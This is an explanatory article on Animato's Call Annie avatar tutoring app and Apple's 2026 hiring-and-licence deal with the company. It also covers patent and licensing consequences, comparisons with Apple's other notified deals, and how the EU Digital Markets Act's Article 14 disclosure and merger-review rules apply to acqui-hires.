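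But the design had a weakness in teaching pronunciation. ChatGPT received a transcript, and a good speech recogniser writes down the word the speaker meant. If a learner says "sheep" for "ship" and the recogniser corrects it from the context, ChatGPT cannot detect the mistake from the text. Learners praised the app for understanding them well, and the French reviewer found that it coped with a French accent better than Apple's assistant, Siri. This tolerance of accents makes conversation pleasant but also hides errors. Animato advertised help with pronunciation, so it may have added software that analysed the sound directly, though it described none.

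In May 2023, a user reported that Call Annie supported only English. By the end, according to MacRumors, its tutors also taught Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin and Korean.

### Subscriptions and audience

*Call Annie* remained free to download, but Animato added subscriptions. Around version 3.0.7, American users paid $17.99 a month or $99.99 a year. The British listing for version 3.5.8 shows two prices for each plan, £12.99 or £14.99 a month and £79.99 or £89.99 a year. Animato also sold credits, at £9.99 for 1,000, but did not explain in the listing what they were for.

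The paid version, CallAnnie Super, offered unlimited calls, custom lessons and mini-games, characters that users could redesign, and a choice of AI models. AppFollow's *Annie* lists ChatGPT, Llama, Gemini and Grok. There's AI For That's *Call Annie* lists ChatGPT and Claude, and describes calls as "extended" where other copies of the description say they are unlimited. If "extended" is the later wording, Animato may have been trying to limit its costs, but the copy is undated. In either version, Animato could now replace the language model, while the animated face and the lessons remained its own.

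Call Annie had a rating of 4.7 out of 5 from 4,280 reviews on AppWisp. The complaints were mostly about money: constant prompts to upgrade, a payment screen that users could leave only by closing the app, and paid subscriptions that did not work. One Australian reviewer alleged that the good reviews were "fake and bought" but offered no evidence.

Estimates of the app's audience are rough. AppWisp puts total installs at more than 500,000. Apple does not publish install counts, so the site must have inferred the number. Installs also include people who watched Frantz's video, tried the app once and deleted it. Toolbit's *Call Annie* page estimates that the website had 72,100 visits a month in mid-2025, with Pakistan, the United States and Vietnam as the largest sources. The traffic from Pakistan and Vietnam is consistent with an app for practising English. The *Call Annie* directory page with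 Rossi's answers gives 11,000 visits for an unstated month.

### Does a tutor need a face?

Animato's business depended on the idea that people would rather talk to a face than to a voice. Primas agrees and calls for a visual layer in most conversations with AI, arguing that people pay more attention and understand more with one. But Primas has a commercial interest, since LemonSlice sells avatars, and supported the point with a story about President Trump, who reportedly stayed ten minutes with a Theodore Roosevelt avatar instead of making the short visit planned. One person's visit to a new exhibit is poor evidence that a face would still help someone in the third month of learning Spanish.

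Reactions to Call Annie were mixed on whether the face helped. Joe's new ease with video calls suggests that the face helped him in a way a voice would not have, but TechRadar's reviewer found it easier to confide in a text box than in a face. The most informative reactions came from AppleVis users, many of whom could not see Annie but still praised the fast replies and natural conversation. A good part of the app's appeal therefore did not depend on the animation.

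A controlled study would randomly give half the learners the face and voice and the other half only the voice, with the same language model and lessons. After some weeks, examiners who did not know which version each learner had used would test everyone's speaking. Animato already had a button that switched the face off, so it could have run this test cheaply, but no such comparison is on record.

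The study would need about 400 learners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations in test scores. For an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs about 16/d² learners. A pilot with 20 learners in each group would detect only very large effects and would probably miss a small but useful one.

### ChatGPT's own voice and the end of the app

When Call Annie came out, it had a voice and a face, which ChatGPT's own app lacked. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice in September 2023. A reviewer of Call Annie who prayed and read the Bible with one of its characters, Sarah, wrote afterwards that Animato's voices felt "a little too not human" next to ChatGPT's new ones. In December 2024, OpenAI started its own phone line (Brinkmann, 2024). It gave callers in the United States and Canada 15 free minutes a month, which was Samantha's original idea on a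 smaller scale.

OpenAI's voices probably weakened Call Annie's appeal as a general assistant, but this is an inference, since Animato never gave it as a reason for anything it did. Such competition could explain the move into language lessons, because a small company has a better chance with a specialised product than by competing with ChatGPT directly. A simpler explanation is that Animato noticed how many of its users were practising English. The app also survived the competition, and Animato kept adding features and languages for well over a year after ChatGPT gained speech.

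The last firmly dated update was on 5 June 2025, according to AppWisp. AppFollow lists 18 July 2025, which may only be the day it refreshed its page, but it also shows a new title, "Annie: Language tutor & friend", so Animato may have made changes after June. Similarweb still tracked the Android version on 3 December 2025, less than seven weeks before Apple notified the Commission. The press reported no closing date from Animato, but according to MacRumors, the App Store listings were removed after the deal with Apple.

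## January 2026: what Apple obtained and how it compares with Apple's other deals

Apple and Animato have not published their contract. The public has only the notice on the Commission's list, which Mendes reproduces in full. One sentence of the notice covers the hiring right, the licence and the patent applications, and the rest describes the two companies' businesses.

The sentence is in the future tense ("will have the right") because a gatekeeper has to notify the Commission before carrying out a deal. The sentence therefore records what the companies intended in January 2026. It doesn't mention Call Annie's subscribers, the transcripts of their calls or Animato's debts, all of which would have come with a purchase of the whole company.

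### The right to hire

California law voids almost every agreement that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, so Apple did not need Animato's permission to make job offers. Apple probably wanted this clause to protect it from lawsuits. A startup that shows its code to a possible buyer often makes the buyer promise not to recruit its staff if the talks fail, and a right to hire releases the buyer from that promise. Engineers also normally have to keep an employer's secrets after they leave. If the person who wrote Annie's lip-movement software did similar work at Apple a month later, Animato could accuse both the engineer and Apple of misusing its secrets, unless it had agreed not to.

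The phrase "certain employees" implies a list of people, which the contract presumably contains. In deals like this, the buyer often pays the full amount only if enough of the people on the list accept its job offers. It is not known whether Apple's contract has such a condition.

Neither MacRumors nor Mendes names anyone who moved from Animato to Apple. Rossi, a former Apple engineer, is the obvious candidate, but that is a guess. Staffing details are also missing for a later deal that gave Apple a similar right to hire from Huxe, a startup that made personalised audio briefings. Rechsteiner (2026) points out in *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»* that the notice does not reveal which employees Apple could hire or whether anyone has moved.

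Patent records may eventually help, because Apple has to name Rossi as an inventor on any application it files for Rossi's new work. But an application filed after the January 2026 notification would normally become public in July 2027 at the earliest. Rossi's name alone would not be enough, because Apple can still file follow-up applications on work Rossi did at Apple before 2022.

### The licence

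The notice doesn't define "intellectual property rights". For a company like Animato, the term could cover:

- copyright in the source code of Call Annie and Animato Studio, and in any characters that people drew
- the trained networks, meaning the numerical weights without which the code cannot animate a face
- trade secrets, such as how Animato prepared its training videos or which shortcuts kept the animation smooth on an iPhone 12

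The law protects these to different degrees. Copyright covers the text of a program but not the method behind it, so anyone may write new code that does the same thing. It is unsettled whether copyright covers trained weights, because a computer calculates them. A careful contract would list the weights separately and treat them as confidential. Annie's portrait, the most recognisable thing Animato had, may be among the least protected, because US copyright law requires a human author and the portrait came from Midjourney.

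Besides permission to use Animato's software, Apple needs the source code and the weights in a form its engineers can retrain, so the contract presumably requires Animato to hand them over. The App Store version of Call Annie was a compiled program, which is very hard to modify. Animato could license only what it owned, which excludes ChatGPT and any speech software it rented from suppliers.

Animato can license the same code and networks to others or sell them outright. Under US copyright law, Apple's licence would normally survive a sale if it is in writing and signed. But if the engineers who understand the code now work at Apple, nobody at Animato can explain or repair the software for another customer.

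The notice omits several terms that determine a licence's value: its duration, whether Apple can share the code with contractors, and whether Animato has any claim to improvements Apple makes.

### The patent applications

The notice refers to "Animato's patent applications" without the word "certain", so the transfer probably covers all of them. It mentions no granted patents, which fits a company founded in late 2022, since US patent examination usually takes more than two years.

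The most important part of an application is its claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover. The examiner compares them with earlier patents, papers and products, and usually rejects at least some of them at first. The applicant then argues back or narrows the claims, often more than once. Apple can now handle this exchange itself. It may also rewrite the claims to cover products that other companies have released since Animato filed, if Animato's original description supports the new wording. While an application is pending, Apple can also file further applications based on the same description.

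A patent application changes owners through a signed document called an assignment, which the new owner can record at the patent office. Recording is voluntary, but an owner who waits too long can lose the patent to a later buyer who didn't know about the first sale. Apple therefore has good reason to record the transfer, though the public can't see the record until the application itself becomes public.

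The US patent office publishes most applications about 18 months after their earliest filing date. There are two main exceptions:

- An applicant who does not intend to seek patents abroad can ask the office to keep the application secret until it grants a patent.
- A provisional application, a cheap placeholder that secures a filing date for one year, goes through no examination and stays unpublished unless the applicant follows it with a full one.

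No published patent application in Animato's name is known, so nobody outside the deal can tell what the inventions are, who made them or how broad the claims are. The applications may not name the company, because an application can list its inventors alone.

US law gives inventors one year to apply for a patent after they make an invention available to the public. Call Annie's animated face came out on 26 April 2023, so Animato had until 26 April 2024 to apply for a patent on the methods in that version. The patent office should have published any such application by late October 2025, unless Animato asked to keep it secret. Applications on later features could be more recent. Anything Animato filed before Apple's notification should be public by about 19 July 2027, again unless Animato asked for secrecy.

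### An example: a rival licenses Animato's code

Because the code and the patent applications now have different owners, a company could pay Animato for its software and still need Apple's permission to use it. Suppose that Animato applied for a patent on 1 September 2024. In this invented example, the main claim covers a phone app that does three things:

1. It receives synthetic speech before playing it.
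2. It works out the face's movements from a stretch of sound that includes some the user has not heard yet.
3. It switches to a smaller network when the phone is under strain.

Apple takes over the application in early 2026, and the patent office publishes it in March. In June 2026, a rival language-tutoring company licenses Animato's code and builds it into an app. In June 2027, the patent office grants Apple the patent.

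The rival has not infringed copyright, since Animato still owns the code and gave permission. But the app does all three things in the claim, so it infringes Apple's patent from the day of the grant. Apple could demand a royalty or ask a court to stop the app in the United States. If the rival knew of the published application and the claims did not change much before the grant, Apple could also claim a reasonable royalty for the months between publication and the grant.

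The rival could avoid infringing by removing the third feature, since an app has to do everything in a claim to infringe it. The rival would also be safe if the examiner refused the patent or allowed only a narrower claim that the app didn't meet. Writing new code would not help, because a patent covers the method no matter who wrote the program.

The same patent would apply to Animato, which could infringe it by running its own code. The companies' lawyers will have known this, so the contract probably deals with it. The rival's position would depend on terms that neither company has published:

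- Apple may have given Animato a licence back under the future patents. If Animato can pass that licence on to its customers, the rival is covered.
- Apple may have promised not to sue Animato's customers.
- The contract may forbid Animato to license the code to Apple's competitors, in which case the rival could not have got it legitimately.

The date of the rival's licence also matters, because a buyer of patent rights generally has to respect licences the seller has already granted. A customer that obtained patent rights from Animato in 2025 would therefore keep them, though no such customer is known. The rival's contract might also oblige Animato to cover the rival's losses, but Animato could pay only with whatever money it has left.

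A lawsuit of this kind would be unusual for Apple. According to ip fray, the company has not started patent litigation in more than a decade except in retaliation. The rival would therefore run the greatest risk if it sued Apple first. But Apple could later sell the patent to a company more willing to sue, and the rival cannot rely on Apple's past restraint unless Apple commits to it in writing.

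### The price

The price of the Animato deal is not public. The Commission probably has a figure, because the DMA requires an Article 14 notification to include the deal's value or an estimate of it, but the published notice does not give one.

A single figure for the price could also be misleading, because Apple would pay Animato for the licence and the patent applications but pay the engineers directly, through salaries, signing bonuses and Apple shares. If Apple paid the company $2 million and promised the staff $6 million in shares over four years, reports could correctly put the price at either $2 million or $8 million, depending on whether they counted the shares.

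The split matters to investors, who share only in the money that reaches the company. If AI Grant invested in Animato on its published terms, it put in $250,000 under a SAFE. Under a standard SAFE, if the company is sold or dissolved, the investor gets its money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If most of the value went into pay packages, there might have been little left for ordinary shareholders after that repayment.

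Apple's other small deals provide no prices for comparison. *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe* (Bergmann, 2026) reports no price for Huxe, which had raised $4.6 million from investors. The sums Apple paid for the music software startup Samplab and the data company Ascend.io are also unknown.

### Apple's other notified deals

A year earlier, Apple had made a deal with another avatar company, TrueMeeting, which was founded in 2019 as CommonGround-AI and had offices in Tel Aviv and Silicon Valley. TrueMeeting's app scanned a person's face with a smartphone and used the resulting avatar in video chats. Road to VR's *Apple Acquires Digital Avatar Company TrueMeeting to Bolster Vision Pro Personas* reports that Apple obtained the company's 3D avatar technology and hired some of its employees. Because Apple bought this technology outright, it can keep competitors from using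 TrueMeeting's code. Its licence from Animato does not let it do the same with Animato's code.

The oldest comparable deal was for Mayday Labs, a Canadian startup with an AI-assisted calendar app. MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition Hints at Upgraded Calendar App on iOS 19 or Beyond* (2025) reports that Apple acquired the startup's intellectual property and the right to make job offers to some of its staff. The founder, Jeremy Bell, confirmed a sale in an April 2024 blog post without naming Apple, and later deleted the post.

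The table compares these deals with five others and adds Q.ai, an Israeli AI company, as an example of a full purchase. *Apple moves its deal team back under the CFO after seven years* (Constantin, 2026) puts the price of Q.ai at about $2 billion. A dash means the coverage gives no detail.

| Startup | Notified | Became public | Staff | Technology and patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayday Labs (calendar) | April 2024 | May 2025 | Right to make job offers | Apple bought the intellectual property |
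| TrueMeeting (avatars) | 24 January 2025 | By 26 May 2025 | Apple hired a number of employees | Apple bought technology, intellectual property and physical assets |
| WhyLabs (AI monitoring) | 24 January 2025 | By 26 May 2025 | Deal to hire employees | — |
| PromptAI | — | By 19 May 2026 | — | — |
| Animato (avatars) | 19 January 2026 | 19 May 2026 | Right to make job offers and hire | Non-exclusive licence; Apple acquires the patent applications |
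| Huxe (audio briefings) | 9 June 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Right to make job offers | Non-exclusive licence |
| Samplab (music editing) | 17 June 2026 | 19 October 2026 | Apple offers jobs to some employees | Apple buys certain assets through a subsidiary |
| Ascend.io (data automation) | 30 June 2026 | 30 October 2026 | Right to make job offers and hire | Non-exclusive licence; Apple receives certain patents |
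| Q.ai (full purchase) | — | 2026 | Stay with the company, now Apple's | Stay with the company, now Apple's |

PromptAI has the emptiest row. Mendes names it as a similar arrangement but does not give its terms.

The dates in the "Notified" column come from the Commission's list, and the press disagrees about what they mean. AppleInsider's *Apple buys two EU firms to improve Apple Intelligence Apple Vision Pro* treats them as publication dates and concludes that Apple probably acquired TrueMeeting and WhyLabs in late 2024. It cites Apple's deal for the image-editing company Pixelmator, which the list dates to 11 February 2025 although the deal had been public since November 2024. Bergmann takes the listed date for Huxe, 9 June 2026, as the day Apple made the agreement, while Rechsteiner takes it as the day Apple informed the Commission.

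Rechsteiner's reading fits the evidence best. The Animato, Huxe and Ascend.io deals each became public exactly four months after the listed date, which matches the Commission's minimum delay. For Samplab, and for TrueMeeting and WhyLabs, the four months ended on a Saturday, and the new entries were reported the following Monday in *Apple strikes deal with AI startup that lets musicians rework recorded music* (Mendes, 2026) and *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators* (Boyce, 2025). This pattern would be a remarkable coincidence if the listed dates were publication dates. Pixelmator also fits if the companies agreed on the sale in November and Apple notified the Commission in February.

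The notification date does not show when a deal took effect. Verdict's *Apple acquires TrueMeeting to boost Vision Pro capabilities* (2025) cites the Israeli newspaper Globes as reporting that Israel's competition authority approved the TrueMeeting deal in 2025. Apple is therefore unlikely to have completed that takeover in late 2024.

A published deal can also go unnoticed. Mayday Labs received wide attention only about 13 months after the April 2024 date, when reporters went through a list of acquisitions. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 19 could bring AI to the Calendar app per just-revealed acquisition*, the list covered 18 months of deals by Apple and other large companies.

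#### Owning the technology or licensing it

The main difference between these deals is who owns the technology afterwards. Apple bought the technology of Mayday Labs and TrueMeeting, and at least some of Samplab's. It took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Animato, Huxe and Ascend.io. The Ascend.io deal is the closest match to Animato's. Evans (2026), in *Apple acquires Sean Knapp’s Ascend.io*, quotes a notice with the same three parts, except that Apple receives "certain patents owned by Ascend" instead of patent applications. Ascend.io dates from 2015, so it had time to obtain patents. The word "certain" suggests that it kept some of them.

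Apple took ownership of patents but only a licence to code, possibly because it wants patents it can use against companies that sue it. A non-exclusive patent licence would let Apple use the invention, but normally only the patent's owner can sue over it or threaten to. To use a program, Apple needs only permission and a copy.

Other products besides Call Annie also ended around the time of such deals. Huxe shut down its service on 28 May 2026, 12 days before Apple's notification. Ascend.io announced on its website that it was winding down. Samplab's case is the best documented. According to *Apple übernimmt «Ascend.io» und Schweizer KI-Audio-Startup «Samplab»* (Rechsteiner, 2026), the company announced in late June that its service would end, and it refunded the unused part of annual subscriptions. In early July it became Quitten GmbH, which still belongs to the two founders. The service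 ended on 17 September, and its web address now leads to Apple's site.

Animato may have few or no staff left. Whether it has tried to license its code to anyone else is unknown.

### Does Apple now prefer acqui-hires?

ip fray sees a pattern in Apple's recent notices, with hiring rights, licences and transfers of selected assets taking the place of full acquisitions. MacTechNews calls all three of the June 2026 deals acqui-hires, although the Samplab notice describes a purchase of assets. It is tempting to conclude that Apple now prefers to hire a startup's people and license its technology.

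A rough count does not support that. Three of the deals disclosed in 2026 combine hiring rights with a non-exclusive licence: Animato, Huxe and Ascend.io. Samplab is an asset purchase. The press describes at least three others as purchases of companies:

- Q.ai
- the maker of Color.io, a tool for colour grading, which Christoffel (2026), in *Apple’s latest acquisition further confirms a new priority for the company*, reported in May
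- PlasmaSolve, a Czech materials research company, which Rechsteiner says became known in August

That makes three licence deals out of seven, though the count is uncertain because reporters use words like "acquires" loosely. Rechsteiner, for example, writes in the headline that Apple is taking over Ascend.io, but describes a right to hire and a licence in the article.

The comparison changes when the deals are measured by price. Q.ai alone cost about $2 billion, compared with the $3 billion Apple paid in 2014 for Beats, still its largest acquisition. The prices of the three licence deals are undisclosed, but a deal with a startup that had raised $4.6 million is very unlikely to have cost close to $2 billion.

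The Commission's list is also incomplete, because it contains only deals that Apple notified as concentrations in the digital sector. A purchase of a whole software company clearly counts as a concentration, but a deal to hire five engineers and license some code may not. If Apple decides that it doesn't, the public may never hear of it, so the list could miss more acqui-hires than software company purchases. But the list also leaves out purchases of companies outside the digital sector. Christoffel writes that Apple never officially reveals most of its acquisitions, so the missing deals could easily outnumber the seven counted here.

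The hardest part of the claim to test is whether Apple makes deals like Animato's more often than it used to. The list of its acquisitions covers only the period since the EU designated it a gatekeeper in September 2023, so it may have made many such deals in 2015 without anyone noticing. The increase in reported acqui-hires since 2024 could mean only that more of them become public.

Apple's finances do not suggest that it is pulling back from acquisitions either. Constantin reports that in May 2026, when Apple had about $54 billion more cash than debt, chief financial officer Kevan Parekh dropped the company's target of holding roughly equal amounts of each. Analysts took this as a sign that Apple wanted room for acquisitions.

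Between January and June 2026, Apple notified at least three deals in which it took hiring rights and a non-exclusive licence from a small startup. All three startups have closed or are closing their products. In its deals with Mayday Labs and TrueMeeting, in 2024 and early 2025, Apple bought the technology instead. The newer deals could be the start of a change in how Apple deals with small startups, but the Samplab deal, notified eight days after Huxe, was like the earlier ones.

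## May 2026: how an EU law made the deal public

Neither Apple nor Animato announced the deal. The public learned of it because Article 14 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about certain deals and requires the Commission to publish a list of them. Robertson (2023) notes in *The Future of Digital Mergers in a Post-DMA World* that the Commission's 2020 proposal did not include the list. Lawmakers added it later, along with a duty to pass the information to national competition authorities.

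### Who must report, what and when

The duty falls on the gatekeeper, so Apple had to notify the Commission and Animato did not. According to the European Union's text of the law, a gatekeeper has to report any intended concentration if the target or one of the merging companies:

- provides a core platform service, the DMA's term for the kinds of service it regulates, such as app stores, operating systems and browsers
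- provides any other service in the digital sector
- enables the collection of data

Animato's apps were digital services, so Apple had to report the deal if it was a concentration. Article 14 applies regardless of the price or the target's size, so it covers even deals that are too small for any authority to review under ordinary merger rules.

The gatekeeper must inform the Commission after the companies sign the agreement and before they carry it out. *The European Commission’s Template Relating to the Obligation to Inform*, a 2023 analysis on the blog of legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, notes that a gatekeeper that fails to report a deal, or reports it misleadingly, risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year were about $416 billion, so its maximum fine would be roughly $4 billion. A gatekeeper therefore has good reason to report a deal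 even when it doubts the law covers it.

According to the same analysis, the law's introduction gives four purposes for the duty. The information helps the Commission review which companies are gatekeepers, update the list of services it regulates, and track how easily other companies can challenge the gatekeepers. It also helps national authorities ask the Commission for a merger review.

The notification was useful mainly as a sign of what gatekeepers are looking for in startups. The Animato deal could not have added an avatar service to the list of regulated services, because a service normally needs 45 million monthly users in the EU to be listed, and Call Annie had an estimated 500,000 installs in total.

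### What Apple reported and what the public saw

Apple had to fill in a template that the Commission published in July 2023. Most of the answers are confidential, but Apple also had to write a public summary of up to 500 words. The table compares what the template requires with what the Commission published about Animato.

| Subject | What Apple had to report | What the public summary contains |
|---|---|---|
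| Price | The value of the deal, or an estimate | Nothing |
| Rationale | Why Apple wanted the deal | Nothing |
| Intellectual property | Animato's commercially relevant assets, including its intellectual property rights | The licence and the patent applications, without a description of either |
| Legal classification | Why the deal is a concentration | Nothing |
| Products | What Animato offered and how it overlapped with Apple's products | One sentence on each company's business |
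| Turnover | Both companies' sales in the EU and worldwide | Nothing |
| Other merger reviews | Every country where the companies had notified the deal or had to, and the stage of each review | Nothing |

The Animato summary has only 72 words, and 24 of them describe Apple's own business. According to the European Commission's questions-and-answers page, a public summary should cover the "nature and rationale of the transaction". The Animato summary describes the nature of the deal but gives no reason for it, so outsiders have to guess what Apple wanted from an avatar company, even though Apple must have told the Commission.

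According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, the Commission's template requires more information than Article 14 does and may be disproportionate. For example, the law requires only a list of the EU countries that a deal concerns, whereas the template also covers merger reviews outside Europe. For a very small deal, completing the form could take more work than the deal's effect on competition justifies.

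### From 19 January to 19 May

The Commission waits at least four months before it publishes a summary, so this one could not have appeared before 19 May. That wait is the Commission's own practice. The DMA requires it only to publish a list once a year and to take account of companies' business secrets, so it could have kept the Animato deal off the public list for longer. The Commission gives no reason for the delay, which may be meant to let companies complete a deal and tell their staff and customers before the press does.

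As AppleInsider noted, the companies may not have completed the deal on 19 January. The law sets no fixed number of days between agreement, notification and completion. Apple and Animato could have signed in December 2025 and closed in February 2026, or done everything within a week in January.

An acqui-hire may have several completion dates. The licence could begin on the day of signing, the patent applications could transfer to Apple a month later, and the engineers could start work there on different days after that.

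### A growing number of notifications

Two days after the Animato summary appeared, the Commission sent EU governments and the European Parliament its yearly account of how it applies the DMA. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) gives these totals for notifications under Article 14:

- 2023: 3
- 2024: 16
- 2025: 36

The Animato deal is not among these 55, because Apple notified it in 2026.

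The figure for 2023 covers less than four months, because the Commission designated the first gatekeepers that September. At that rate, there would have been about nine notifications in a full year. The number of gatekeepers has only grown from six to seven since then, which cannot explain a fourfold increase. Gatekeepers may be making more deals, or they may have become more willing to report deals that are not ordinary purchases, but the totals don't show which.

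AI deals were common among the 2025 notifications. Several notifications in both 2024 and 2025 concerned what the Commission calls "acqui-hiring". Apple was not the only gatekeeper to report such deals. The Commission's examples from 2025 include three by Google (Upollo, Logic and Rhythm, and HTC) and one by Amazon (Pixwise). The Commission does not give a total for acqui-hires, so their share of the 36 is unknown.

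### Is hiring staff with a licence a concentration?

Article 14 applies only to concentrations, and a right to hire people is not obviously one, since ordinary hiring is not treated as a merger. The Commission says in the annual report that acqui-hires take different forms, do not always involve shares or assets, and require "a case-by-case analysis".

The licence alone would probably not make the Animato deal a concentration. Under the Commission's 2008 general guidance on EU merger law, a transfer of licences without other assets can qualify only if the licences are exclusive, at least in some territory, and Apple's is non-exclusive. The argument for a concentration therefore depends mainly on the staff, with the licence and the patent applications as additional assets that let them continue their work.

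The wording of the Animato summary is not enough to classify the deal, because "certain employees" could mean some of the staff or all of them. Suppose a startup has ten engineers and one product. If a gatekeeper hires two of the engineers and licenses some code, the other eight can keep developing the product, and the startup remains a competitor. If the gatekeeper hires all ten, takes the same licence and the product closes, the startup's business has in effect moved to the gatekeeper, even though the contracts could be almost identical.

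#### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection is the best guide to how authorities treat a large acqui-hire. According to the Commission's statement, reproduced by IEU Monitoring, that deal reportedly included a waiver of Inflection's legal rights to object to the hiring, as well as the job offers and a non-exclusive licence. Apple's "right to make employment offers" may well serve the same purpose as that waiver.

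Microsoft notified its deal under Article 14 but disputed that it was a concentration, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's article *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?* Apple could likewise have reported the Animato deal as a precaution. Apple gave its view on whether the Animato deal was a concentration in the confidential part of the form.

Britain's CMA, like the Commission, treated the Inflection deal as a merger, though under a different law. British merger control applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a company's activities. Weil, another law firm, notes that the CMA's guidance already allowed a transfer of employees alone to count, but that the authority had not dealt with this kind of acqui-hire before.

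The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, a summary of the decision, explains that the main test was whether another company could continue the business. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team. AI models and chatbots become obsolete quickly without further development, so the CMA considered the developers to be the core of the business. With the licence, they could continue Inflection's existing product plans inside Microsoft. The CMA added that acquiring a team with relevant know-how, "even without further assets", may fall under British merger control.

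The CMA also needed a link to the British market, and found it in the two companies' combined share of UK visits to chatbot websites, which was above 25%. Inflection contributed between 0 and 5 percentage points. The CMA counted visits to OpenAI's ChatGPT toward Microsoft's share because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and ChatGPT presumably accounted for most of the combined share.

According to Bird & Bird's article, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, was still examining whether the Inflection deal was a concentration and whether it had a sufficient link with Germany. In November 2024 the authority concluded that the hiring and the licence together were a concentration, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for German merger control to apply.

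So all three authorities were willing to treat hiring combined with a non-exclusive licence as a merger. In that case nearly the whole team moved, and it is not known whether that happened at Animato. Call Annie's closure makes the two deals look more alike, since it suggests that Animato gave up its main business. But Apple has not launched a language tutor to replace Call Annie. If anything continued inside Apple, it was the development of avatars, not the service Animato's customers paid for.

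### What notification does not do

The Commission neither approves nor blocks a deal when it receives an Article 14 notification, so it did not clear Apple's deal with Animato. The gatekeeper may complete the deal the next day without waiting for a reply. Robertson writes that the only direct consequence of a notification is that the Commission informs the national authorities and publishes the information.

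The DMA lets the Commission temporarily ban a gatekeeper from certain acquisitions, but only as a remedy for systematic breaches of the DMA's other rules. This requires at least three non-compliance decisions against the company within eight years and a finding that it has maintained or strengthened its position. According to the annual report, the Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store. Apple has appealed. A second case, on the terms for alternative app stores, was still open in March 2026. Apple was therefore some way from meeting the conditions for a ban when it made the Animato deal.

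#### How a small deal can still reach the Commission

Notification can lead to a review indirectly, because Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets a national authority ask the Commission to examine a deal that falls below the EU's own thresholds. The deal must affect trade between EU countries and threaten to significantly affect competition in the country making the request.

In 2021 the Commission announced that it would accept such requests even from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves. It applied the policy to Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company that was buying the cancer-test developer Grail. A lower EU court upheld the policy in 2022. Robertson concluded in March 2023 that a gatekeeper could never be sure a deal would escape review, however small the target.

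On 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the Illumina deal and overturned the policy, as Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2024) reports. A country can now refer a deal only if its own law allows it to review that deal, so the seven countries withdrew their requests concerning Inflection.

After the judgment, a referral of the Animato deal would have required these steps:

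1. The Commission passes Apple's information to the national authorities.
2. One of them establishes that the deal is a concentration that it can review under its own law.
3. It sends the Commission a request within 15 working days of being notified of the deal or becoming aware of it.
4. The Commission decides whether to accept.

The second step would have been the hardest. Some countries review deals above a certain price, even if the target has low sales. Robertson gives the thresholds as €200 million in Austria and €400 million in Germany. Spain uses a market share threshold of 30%, or 50% if the target's turnover is no more than €10 million. Animato's price and market share are unknown, but nothing suggests that a startup with one known investment, probably of $250,000, came near any of these thresholds.

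The more realistic route is a call-in power, which lets an authority demand notification of a deal below its thresholds. By 2025, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden had such powers. In 2024, Italy used its power to refer the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, to the Commission, which accepted the referral and cleared the purchase that December. Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

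Italy can call in a small deal if the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion, and Apple's alone is many times that. But the Italian authority must also see a concrete risk to competition in Italy. Such a risk is hard to find here, because Apple did not sell a language tutor and Animato was one of many small companies making animated faces.

The deadline in the third step could also matter. If the Commission passed on Apple's information on 19 January and that was enough to start the 15-working-day period, the period ended on about 9 February, more than three months before the public heard of the deal. A rival or customer who learned of the deal then would have been too late to prompt a direct request. A call-in power leaves more time, because the authority can first order the company to notify the deal, and the period then runs from that notification. There is no public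 record of any country calling in or referring the Animato deal.

### Do acqui-hires avoid scrutiny?

In reporting the Animato deal, Mendes linked the spread of such deals, especially with AI startups, to the fact that regulators now scrutinize outright acquisitions more closely. This implies that companies choose this structure to avoid merger review.

This explanation of the Animato deal is weak, because buying the whole company would almost certainly not have led to a mandatory review either. The EU requires a review only if at least two of the companies involved each have EU sales of more than €250 million, or more than €100 million under an alternative test. At about €100 a year per subscriber, Animato would have needed a million paying users in the EU to reach the lower figure, twice the estimated number of people worldwide who ever installed Call Annie. In the United States, companies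 generally had to report a purchase to regulators in January 2026 only if it was worth more than about $126 million.

The deal's structure did not keep it secret either. Apple would have had to send the same Article 14 notification for a full purchase, and the summary would have appeared after the same four months. Apple may have had other reasons to avoid buying the company, such as not wanting its debts, subscribers or stored transcripts.

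The argument is stronger for large deals. PYMNTS, a business news site, gives three examples that it says "sidestepped traditional mergers": Microsoft's $650 million arrangement with Inflection, Google's recruitment of the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google's hiring from the coding startup Windsurf. Buying Inflection for that price would have far exceeded the American notification threshold. A non-exclusive licence and job offers generally don't count as a purchase of assets under the American rules, so this structure can determine whether a deal has to be notified.

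An acqui-hire also lets the buyer argue that the deal is not a concentration, as Microsoft did in the case of Inflection, which it could not do if it bought all of the company's shares. Meanwhile, the buyer can go ahead with the deal. Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March 2024. According to the CMA's timetable, the formal inquiry ran from 16 July to 4 September. By the time it ended, Inflection's former staff had worked at Microsoft for more than five months. If the CMA had found a problem, the deal would have been hard to undo, because an authority can order a company to sell a factory or a subsidiary but cannot order engineers to return to their old employer.

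However, the CMA carried out a full first-phase review of Microsoft's deal, and the Bundeskartellamt examined it too. The Commission was preparing to do the same, but the Illumina judgment stopped it. That judgment concerned the small size of a target's business, not acqui-hires, and it would also have stopped a referral by those seven countries if Microsoft had bought every share in Inflection.

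#### Would more reviews be useful?

Microsoft held that hiring talent promotes competition, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. This is a good argument about ordinary recruitment, because if engineers can move freely, startups and large companies have to compete for them with better pay and more interesting work. It is less convincing when one company hires almost a whole team at once and the team's old product loses its developers.

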